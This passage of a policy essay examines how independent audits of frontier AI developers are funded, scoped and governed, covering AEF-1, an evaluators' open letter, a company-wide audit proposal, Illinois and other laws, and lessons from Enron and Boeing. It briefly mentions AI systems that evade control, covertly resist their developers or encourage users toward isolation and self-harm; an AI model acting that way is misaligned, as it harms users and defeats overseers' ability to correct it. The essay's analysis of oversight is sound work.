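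A pooled fund would most closely resemble the central payments in Gujarat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading developers each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. It estimated that this would come to $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would owe its contract to the company it was examining. Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, has also said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

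Developers would still have a say in the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' Frontier Model Forum to provide the first money, and they want industry, academics and nonprofits to draw up the list of approved methods together. A danger that no approved method covers could go unexamined. Developers might also stop contributing if they disliked the fund's choices, unless the law required them to pay. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show how serious these risks are, because the researchers raised the money for the central fund and the factories paid nothing into it.

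Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an assessor that had worked with a single company for a set period. Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years at one factory, but the readings were still false. A factory can replace one lenient auditor with another, so rotation would probably do more good if the fund chose the replacement.

Supporters of licensed verifiers worry that governments understand AI less well than developers do and write rules too slowly. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading version of their proposal, in which the government decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations to certify that developers meet them. These verifiers would work more closely with the technology than any agency, and competition would push them to keep their standards current. Some American states have begun to adopt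 the idea.

AI Frontiers objects that a developer would usually select and pay its own verifier, so verifiers would compete for the approval of the companies they certify. Gujarat's old system was close to this design. Its auditors were licensed, had an official list of what to measure and could lose their licence, but audit prices still fell below the cost of doing the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit behind much of the model legislation, told CNBC that without government oversight, verifiers that depend on large AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour.

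A government could avoid much of this by assigning verifiers itself and having someone repeat a sample of their tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But the audit firms there were fairly interchangeable, whereas AI evaluators specialise. A random draw might send biologists to study a system for monitoring agents. The government would have to draw within each speciality, and some specialities may have only two or three groups.

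AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer has to pay claims if a danger it missed causes harm, so it has a reason to look where trouble is likely, including places the developer would prefer to leave out. It also has a reason not to compete by being lenient, since leniency would eventually lead to claims. Steam boilers provide a precedent. After one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association grew into the safety inspection group TÜV.

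Boilers exploded one at a time, though, while a single AI disaster could cause far more damage than any insurer could cover. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion in capital, and a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year. But the insurer can't lose more than its $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year, and it has little reason to spend more than that on looking for the danger. Koivula and Tlaie similarly argue that because AI risks are systemic and global, they are much harder to insure than car accidents. Insurance therefore seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms. Insurers would also have little interest in harms that nobody can sue over.

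The case for public auditors is stronger where the dangers are worst. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the evaluations that matter most for safety, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. They think private auditors under public oversight could handle most checks of governance and security, as well as tests that only need the finished model.

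Their comparison describes how industries divide the work, but it doesn't measure which arrangement prevents more accidents. Stein and colleagues also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI, and it would have to compete with the salaries that already make it hard for METR to recruit. In Gujarat, the court created private audits in 1996 because state inspections seemed to be failing, which is another reason for caution about relying on government auditors.

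Governments also have their own priorities. In June 2026, the White House told OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and began approving customers one at a time, mainly because of concerns about hacking. Hashim was glad that the government was acting, but pointed out that it had not defined what would make a model safe to release. Without that definition, developers can't prepare for the review and the public can't tell what approval means.

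A public body may also help develop a test without being sure of seeing the results. In early 2025 the American institute that later became CAISI agreed to develop tests with Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, developers could take the tests with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. A developer with poor results would presumably be less willing to share them.

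Philanthropy currently pays for most of METR's work and gives it more freedom than a customer would. METR says independent funding lets it follow the research directions it finds most promising. It can publish a proposal that a developer finds inconvenient or spend a year on a method nobody would buy.

Donors also have preferences, and they often give money for a particular subject before the work begins. The Audacious Project's money for METR was part of about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the research organisation RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. *Funders*, the research group Epoch AI's list of its larger gifts, includes $2.7 million from Coefficient Giving in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres. But it also includes $22.7 million from the same donor in October for general support. An organisation with that much unrestricted money can choose many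 of its own questions, though it will still want to know what the donor thinks of them.

Funders can also influence what researchers propose before anyone applies for a grant. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, it published a call for proposals arguing that evaluations of what models can do were not on track to play the role people expected of them. That was probably right, but a researcher looking for a grant that year would have had a better chance with a proposal to test capabilities than with one to interview people who had lost their jobs.

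Some critics suspect that donors may also have a financial interest in the developers. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers the writer Kevin Bass's claim that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient's chief executive said that the shares had not gone to Coefficient. Neither Coefficient nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, appears on METR's public list of supporters, but the list is incomplete.

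A ban on money from developers and their employees would not cover a foundation that holds a developer's shares. An evaluator could address this by asking large donors to disclose such holdings and publishing their answers. Funding could also bias an evaluator toward alarming findings. Donors who fear a catastrophe may be more likely to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a reassuring one, and an evaluator would know that.

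A mixture of donors would help with both problems. METR's list of donors includes the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. These donors are unlikely to agree about everything.

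## What do standards and laws say about an audit's scope?

Donors who disagree may pay for different questions to be examined. None of them can make a developer accept a question, but a standard or a law might. Some experts warned in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that without either, the companies that build the most powerful models could dictate how outsiders examine them.

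For each rule, it matters who sets the audit's question at the start and whether the auditor can widen it after seeing some of the evidence. The rules that existed by December 2026 deal mostly with money, conflicts of interest and access, and few give the auditor a right to widen the question.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, according to NPR. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first to adopt the standard.

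Its clause on access, quoted in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". As with the access METR asked for in its proposal, how much an evaluator sees depends on what somebody has already chosen to evaluate. Suppose an evaluator agrees to test how well a model hacks, and notices that it also encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends. The clause entitles her to whatever access she needs for the hacking test, but not to the records she would need to find out how often the other problem occurs.

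AEF-1 also specifies a length of time, 20 business days, compared with the four SecureBio had. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that with more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, then debug and rerun them. An evaluator with four days mostly has to use tests she built earlier, so she chose most of her questions before seeing the model.

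Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares the clauses on conflicts of interest with the rules of scientific and medical bodies and finds them full of loopholes. The checklist covers whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, but not whether they left such a job last month or have an open offer. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

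One of Bak-Coleman's cases is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. An evaluator had been talking to Anthropic about a job, but the AEF-1 checklist still recorded "No" under simultaneous employment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's evidence for them is METR's statement about the process. AEF-1 also has a general clause requiring that the evaluator has "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and a conscientious evaluator would take that to include a job offer. The loophole therefore helps only someone who fills in the checklist and ignores the general clause. Still, the "No" was a true answer to a question that was too narrow, and audits have the same problem.

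Another clause reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Bak-Coleman points out that this leaves out control by a rival. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't bar it from assessing OpenAI. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them.

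A rival's influence might skew which questions an evaluator asks. An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would look hardest where OpenAI is weakest, which might be quite good for the public. The greater danger is that she would exaggerate what she found.

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. That is probably true of any form that only the evaluator fills in, because the developer promises nothing in it.

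### The evaluators' letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, a large group of evaluators and academics published an open letter on the terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) contains five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose conflicts. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any reward depend on what they find.
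2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, "across a range of priority risk areas", and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer has a limited time to redact, and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
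4. Developers don't retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators can be confident that their funding will survive if they do.
5. Evaluators get the access that highly privileged employees have, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to examine the AI systems, any significant incidents of real-world harm, and the company's practices in training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. OpenAI's November agreement with METR, which leaves out incidents, falls well short of that. So does restricting evaluators to a list of approved employees, if their conversations are meant to be candid.

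But the five conditions don't specify who decides which risk areas have priority. The fourth protects an evaluator's choice of method, and the fifth grants access "for the purposes of their evaluations", so both apply after someone has chosen what to evaluate. A developer could meet all five and still draw up the list of risk areas itself.

The signatories might have struggled to agree on a list. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned for years about machines escaping human control, but also Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Mitch Prinstein, who co-directs a university centre on technology and brain development. An audit that satisfied one of them could easily leave out what another cares about most. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the same month, similarly warns that a badly built system of outside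 assessment could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies better than the public.

On the first condition, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's members are too close to the industry to call themselves independent. He describes the same names recurring on boards, money from the same effective altruist donors, and staff who have moved between companies and evaluators. For instance, Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

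A former adviser may know better than a stranger what to look for, and Bak-Coleman's account doesn't show that any of these people softened a finding. His point is stronger about which questions auditors choose to ask. If the members share donors, employers and friends, they may also share a view of which risks are priorities, and a developer that hired three of them could formally meet the second condition without getting three very different views.

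Under the developers' own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, companies arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", and presumably each company decides when that is.

### A proposal for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which predates the letter, is the most complete proposal for taking that decision away from the company. It sets out a system of audits for companies with the most advanced models. Miles Brundage, who used to head OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, now directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. His many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce.

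They recommend eight principles:

1. Scope of risks: audits cover four categories of risk.
2. Organisational perspective: auditors examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally.
3. Levels of assurance: each audit states how much confidence its conclusions deserve.
4. Access: auditors see enough to justify that confidence, under security rules that protect the company.
5. Continuous monitoring: a conclusion lapses when the assumptions behind it no longer hold.
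6. Independent experts: auditors have no commercial or political ties that could sway them, and know the subject.
7. Rigour: auditors follow a standard process but choose their own methods.
8. Clarity: every report has the same structure and states its scope.

The four categories of risk are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. The last category matters a good deal here because developers' own researchers rarely study addiction, and none of OpenAI's four outside assessors is likely to. With a fixed list, readers could easily see if a developer never mentioned the subject.

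For each category, auditors would check the company's claims, then judge its practices against its own stated policies, the law, and the industry's best practices. The company writes only the first of these, so it could follow a weak policy faithfully and still do badly in the audit.

Brundage and colleagues' seventh principle also lets auditors adjust the scope as issues emerge and define their own criteria instead of validating the ones the company preselected. In the example of the lifts, the engineer could have followed a draught on the fourth floor to the fire doors. The second principle covers the mistake of the tenant who stopped worrying about fire, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error: drawing a conclusion about a whole system after examining one part of it.

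They grade audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Speaks mainly about a particular system, and relies heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the company | Recommended soon for the leading companies |
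| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted, and covers more of the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out deception by the company on anything that matters | Not yet feasible |

The levels combine how deeply an auditor looks with how widely, which could help anyone who has to require an audit without designing it. If a government department buying an AI system required AAL-2, the developer could not meet the requirement with an excellent study of one model. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audits into their purchasing rules.

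The safeguards for independence that Brundage and colleagues propose would close several of the gaps that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

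A weaker part of the plan is that it allows an individual audit to concentrate on a particular domain and asks only that "the ecosystem as a whole" cover everything. If a developer orders an audit of its security from one firm and an audit of its biological safeguards from another, neither firm is responsible for noticing that nobody ordered an audit on addiction. Two of the plan's recommendations might help. One is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The other is research on how many audits take place and how good they are, funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers. Counting the audits by subject would reveal a gap like this fairly quickly.

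All of this is a proposal, and no developer has to follow it. Some of the people who wrote it work for organisations that would gain business from it, which may make them more inclined to believe that many more audits are needed. The details show less sign of that interest, since the proposal asks for cooling-off periods, which auditors who only wanted the work would not have requested.

### What the laws require

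Few governments have gone as far as requiring an outside audit.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit or evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as one way to comply with a binding law | Yes, with exceptions; tests of the model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Companies pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator |
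| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Yes, every year; compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI binds only its signatories. They can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Soon after the Code came out in July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie noted that it requires signatories to have an independent assessment in some situations.

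In that version, signatories bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as doing their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception depends on the developer's own judgement of safety, made before any outside evaluator is involved. The second may matter because so few organisations can do this work.

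The Code is better than most of the rules on the choice of question. Every signatory has to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's own framework leaves out persuasion, but a company that follows the Code can't leave out manipulation.

The Code is vaguer about what evaluators can see. Signatories must provide "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that this may mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't say what any of these involves. They propose a level of access for each:

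- The evaluator can put questions to the model and read its answers, with little background information. This might do for a minor update.
- She can also see some of the model's internal workings and gets substantial information about it, which might suit a model with much greater capabilities than the last one.
- She has full access to the model's internals, can retrain it, and gets comprehensive information. That might suit a release that hangs on the results.

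A developer and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about which of the three is appropriate, and the developer has the model. The Code also leaves open who counts as independent and qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on this question.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a framework for the most serious risks. The law firm Akerman says neither state yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither requires an independent audit. Developers in those states therefore still decide everything about outside audits, including whether to have one.

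California's legislators have considered two bills on AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and each body would propose its own plan for controlling the risks. The certifier would then decide what to examine instead of the developer, though the developer could still pick a certifier whose plan it liked. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. People would know more about who the auditors are, but the bill would not change who decides what they examine.

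### The White House Accord

The American federal government has so far relied on a promise from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, which according to NPR signalled that there would be no government regulation for now. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess the companies' safety practices.

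"Safety practices" could include almost anything in the evaluators' letter, but a company could also fulfil the pledge by having one evaluator examine one narrow question that the company chose itself. No regulator would object, because the accord is voluntary.

OpenAI presented its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and thezvi found that plausible. But it bothered him that OpenAI cited the accord and not Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access. He took this as a sign that the company was retreating to the easier commitment, though he hoped he was wrong. A company that has made two promises will naturally cite the one it has kept, and a weak public standard can make that choice look respectable.

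### Illinois and the developer's own framework

Illinois is the only state of the three to require an audit. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a yearly audit of the developer's internal controls and compliance with the Act. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year.

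The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, divides the choice of what an audit examines between the legislature and the developer. The legislature chose the dangers, which all fall under "catastrophic risk". This means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI system carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control.

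This definition would not cover a chatbot that made a million people slightly more dependent on it, or one that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves on 60 different days. Auditors could not add these cases to the compulsory audit, however obvious they became.

The developer writes the rest in its framework, which has to describe how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise a dangerous capability, the safeguards it applies, how it secures unreleased models, and how it handles the risks of using models internally. The Act doesn't say where a threshold should be or how strong a safeguard has to be. The developer must publish the framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it did.

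The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* calls this audit relatively modest because it verifies compliance with the developer's own published framework and doesn't evaluate what a model can do or whether the safeguards are adequate. The developer therefore largely writes the standard it has to meet.

Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it won't release a model that can help with nerve agents until the safeguards have withstood 40 hours of attack by an outside team. Another developer writes only that it will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk. In 2028 the first developer is in a hurry and stops its test after 36 hours. The second has two of its own engineers spend an afternoon assessing its safeguards, and records their opinion that the safeguards are appropriate. The audit report describes a material deviation for the first developer but none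 for the second.

Everyone involved might be honest, including the second company's engineers. But the first company's lawyers would probably suggest replacing "40 hours" with "extensive testing" before the next audit. The Act would allow this, though the developer would have to publish the new wording and a justification within 30 days. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recognises the difficulty and writes that developers will need to publish concrete frameworks for the audits to fulfil their purpose.

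### What the Illinois auditor can still ask

The auditor's task is somewhat wider than this criticism suggests. She checks compliance with the Act's whole section on frameworks, and some of its requirements don't depend on what the developer wrote. For example, a developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announces that its new model can't help anyone make a weapon, an auditor might have to check that claim against the company's own test results.

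The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. thezvi wanted something close to this from an evaluator but didn't find it in any of OpenAI's four agreements. To judge whether the head of safety can stop a release, for example, an auditor will need to know what happened the last time a head of safety tried.

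The auditor's access follows the same principle as in AEF-1. She can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can require her to read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or make copies.

The Act improves on current practice with redactions. When a developer removes something from a published report, it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. METR and Redwood finished a pilot review in August 2026 whose terms barred them from disclosing that OpenAI had redacted their summary. But in the Senate's version of the Act, state officials who ask for the audit report also get a redacted copy, although another clause assumes that they may sometimes hold an unredacted one.

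The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the results. The Senate's version doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a partnership like the one between Accenture and Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

An auditor who discovers a danger that the framework leaves out has few options. She can report that the framework doesn't cover one of the ten subjects, and she can recommend better procedures for complying with the Act. Nothing in the Senate's text lets her add a test, tighten a threshold or include a harm below the catastrophic level unless the developer agrees.

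Employees may be better placed to report what an audit misses. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois requires an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to the company's officers and directors. Staff who assess risks can also call the attorney general's hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

### The case for enforcing what developers write

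In Illinois, a developer that breaches its own framework breaks the law. This is a good reply to the complaint that developers are marking themselves against their own standard, because before these laws a developer could publish a framework, ignore it, and face nothing worse than criticism. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its procedures work as intended.

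Akerman loosely compares the Act to American securities law, which punishes companies for misleading investors but doesn't tell them which investments are good. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe. That disagreement may help explain why legislators would settle for this approach. If they had written safety thresholds themselves in 2026, they might have chosen bad ones, and a developer could have met those and done nothing more.

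Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers. In the example above, a journalist comparing the two frameworks would see "40 hours" in one and "appropriate" in the other, and could ask the second company why it gave no number. The audit reports would make the comparison more useful, because a promise is worth more once an auditor has checked it. But readers need the frameworks as well as the reports, because someone who saw only that one company had a deviation and the other had none would wrongly conclude that the company without one was doing better.

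Evaluators who need developers' cooperation may not want to compare those developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, METR wrote that it had tried not to invite salient comparisons between them on capabilities or safety. It also thought future assessments should have clearer standards for what a company discloses to the assessor and to the public. A law can require every company to make the same disclosures, which METR had no power to do.

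Illinois's list of ten subjects also lets outsiders influence the developer's standard. The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If most developers came to accept AEF-1's 20 business days, a developer that gave evaluators only four would need to explain why. The framework must also cover how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a company promised in that section to give its evaluators free access to staff, an auditor would check a year later whether they got it.

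Having the state choose the risk areas in advance also has an advantage. In the worked example with ten risk areas, a clean report on four areas that the company picked left the reader's estimate at 50%, while a clean report on four areas picked at random lowered it to 22%. If a law named the four areas, and serious faults were as likely to lie there as anywhere else, a clean report would also lower the estimate to 22%. But a developer that knows from the law in 2026 what an auditor will check in 2028 has time to repair those areas first, and then its clean report is little evidence about the other six. The repairs would still be worth having. Brundage and colleagues want protection against developers who prepare for the criteria, and letting the auditor choose part of each audit would provide some.

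The state can change the list, though slowly. From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, along with any changes it recommends to the Act. If officials learn from those incidents that developers have been leaving out something important, they would have to persuade the legislature to amend the Act before an auditor could insist on examining it.

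## Where does the comparison with other professions fail?

Many people who want AI audits take the financial audits of American public companies as their model. The law has fixed the main question of those audits since the 1930s. A company whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish yearly accounts that follow an outside board's accounting rules. An accounting firm examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly under those rules. The company can't order an opinion that covers its cash but leaves out its debts. If it keeps the auditor from checking something important, such as the inventory in a warehouse, the auditor must disclose this in the opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, won't accept accounts with an opinion qualified in that way.

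An AI developer that narrows an audit faces no such penalty. OpenAI could leave incidents out of METR's assignment and still publicly present the work as an independent assessment.

### Enron and its auditor

Specifying in advance what a financial audit must examine did not protect Enron's investors from a compliant auditor. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company until it went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had moved large debts into separate partnerships that did not appear in its accounts. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

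Enron's fees came to well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so Andersen as a firm would probably have met Anthropic's criterion that an evaluator must not depend financially on the company it evaluates. But the partners in Houston who dealt with Enron had much more to lose than the firm did.

The accounting rules were part of the problem. Enron could leave a partnership out of its accounts if outside investors controlled it and supplied at least 3% of its capital, so it designed partnerships to meet that threshold, though some fell short of it. A settled standard gives an auditor something definite to check, but it also lets a company work out the minimum it has to do.

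Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them, and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Senior auditors now have to wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. Independent directors now hire the auditor, but the company still pays for the audit.

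American rules also bar an auditor from having a significant joint business with a company it audits, so an accounting firm could not have had Accenture's partnership with Anthropic and stayed on as auditor. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the embedded evaluation did not mention the potential conflict. (Accenture was once the consulting side of Andersen's own group. It broke away in 2000, and Andersen then sold consulting to Enron through a newer practice.)

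The comparison also makes financial audits look more reliable than they are. In its 2023 inspections, the oversight board found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board picks many of those audits because they look risky. A weak audit also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. In the case of the German payments company Wirecard, however, the accounting firm EY approved the accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion probably did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that EY had gone more than three years without asking a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money. Nobody had steered EY away from the cash, which is one of the first things an auditor checks.

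### Boeing's delegated inspectors

Aviation is closer to AI in that the manufacturer knows far more about the product than its regulator does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides what an aircraft must be able to do before anyone may sell it, but lets employees on Boeing's payroll carry out many of the checks on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. An international panel of regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the documents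 it gave the FAA. The panel also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether the checks Boeing proposed were adequate. Engineers could do each of those checks properly and still miss the danger.

Boeing employees already knew some of what the FAA needed to know. According to the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey of delegated staff, 39% of those who answered said they perceived undue pressure.

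These findings didn't persuade everyone that delegation was at fault. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary judged the system sound in January 2020, and it would be hard to run without manufacturers' engineers. Congress kept the system that December, but gave the FAA a say over which individuals may act on its behalf and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

The FAA delegated work to Boeing's engineers, wrote the requirements, and could take the work back. An AI developer's safety staff may resemble those engineers, but no one has delegated their work to them. In most places, a developer that tests its own model decides what to examine and acts under its own authority, so the Boeing case probably understates how hard it is to make AI safety audits independent.

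### Engineers without a licence

The people who build AI models also need no licence, and no professional body can bar them from practising. Parsons's case for letting doctors govern themselves relied on each doctor's fear of losing standing with colleagues, and Freidson doubted that even this worked well. AI engineers mostly answer to an employer. Abbott's argument about who defines a problem applies easily to AI, since a company can define a problem just as a profession can. But the arguments for trusting a profession are a poor fit, because they assume its members have duties to someone other than the firm that pays them.

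A company is easier to correct than a profession in one way. The doctors Freidson studied could do little about a bad colleague, whereas an AI developer's chief executive can order every engineer to change a practice within days, and it is clear whom a court would summon if he doesn't.

AI engineering is not a licensed profession, and the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes making it one. Under the scheme in *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), engineers would need a licence to build AI, follow codes written by other engineers, and face fines, suspension or malpractice suits if they broke them. An engineer could then refuse an unsafe deadline by pointing to her licence, much as a surgeon can refuse to cut corners when the hospital wants to save money. In a later law review article, Sharma cites the hundreds of AI tools that developers rushed out to diagnose or predict Covid-19. Studies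 found basic errors in how developers had trained or tested the tools, which would be malpractice under her scheme.

Sharma's article also cites another scholar, Bryan Choi, who thinks the field is too young and divided for a professional standard of care. She replies that this is the reason to organise it, since professions start with crude rules against the worst practices and refine them later. Her argument seems right for basic errors such as untested data, but it is less convincing for assessing whether a model might covertly resist its developer, because nobody yet knows what good practice would be there.

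A licence might also protect engineers less than Sharma hopes. Boeing's delegated engineers felt pressure even though they acted with a regulator's authority, and Andersen's accountants had licences. Her scheme would also let engineers as a group choose the questions. They would be freer than any one company's staff to ask about a rushed release, but they might all overlook the same question, as Parsons's surgeons overlooked whether to operate at all.

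### Few standards and few evaluators

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing can't replace regulation, because auditors need meaningful standards to audit against and companies need strong reasons to comply. They say that even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are at an early stage.

The choice of what to examine matters more in AI audits than in accounting, where a company can't change what the auditor examines. The rules Congress wrote after Enron mainly protect auditors from pressure and conflicts of interest, so legislators who copied them into an AI law would still have to define the scope of audits.

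The field is also tiny. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and they compete for access to a handful of leading developers. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, but an evaluation organisation that loses access to two developers may lose a third of the unreleased models it could examine. Its staff might well have found their next jobs at one of those developers.

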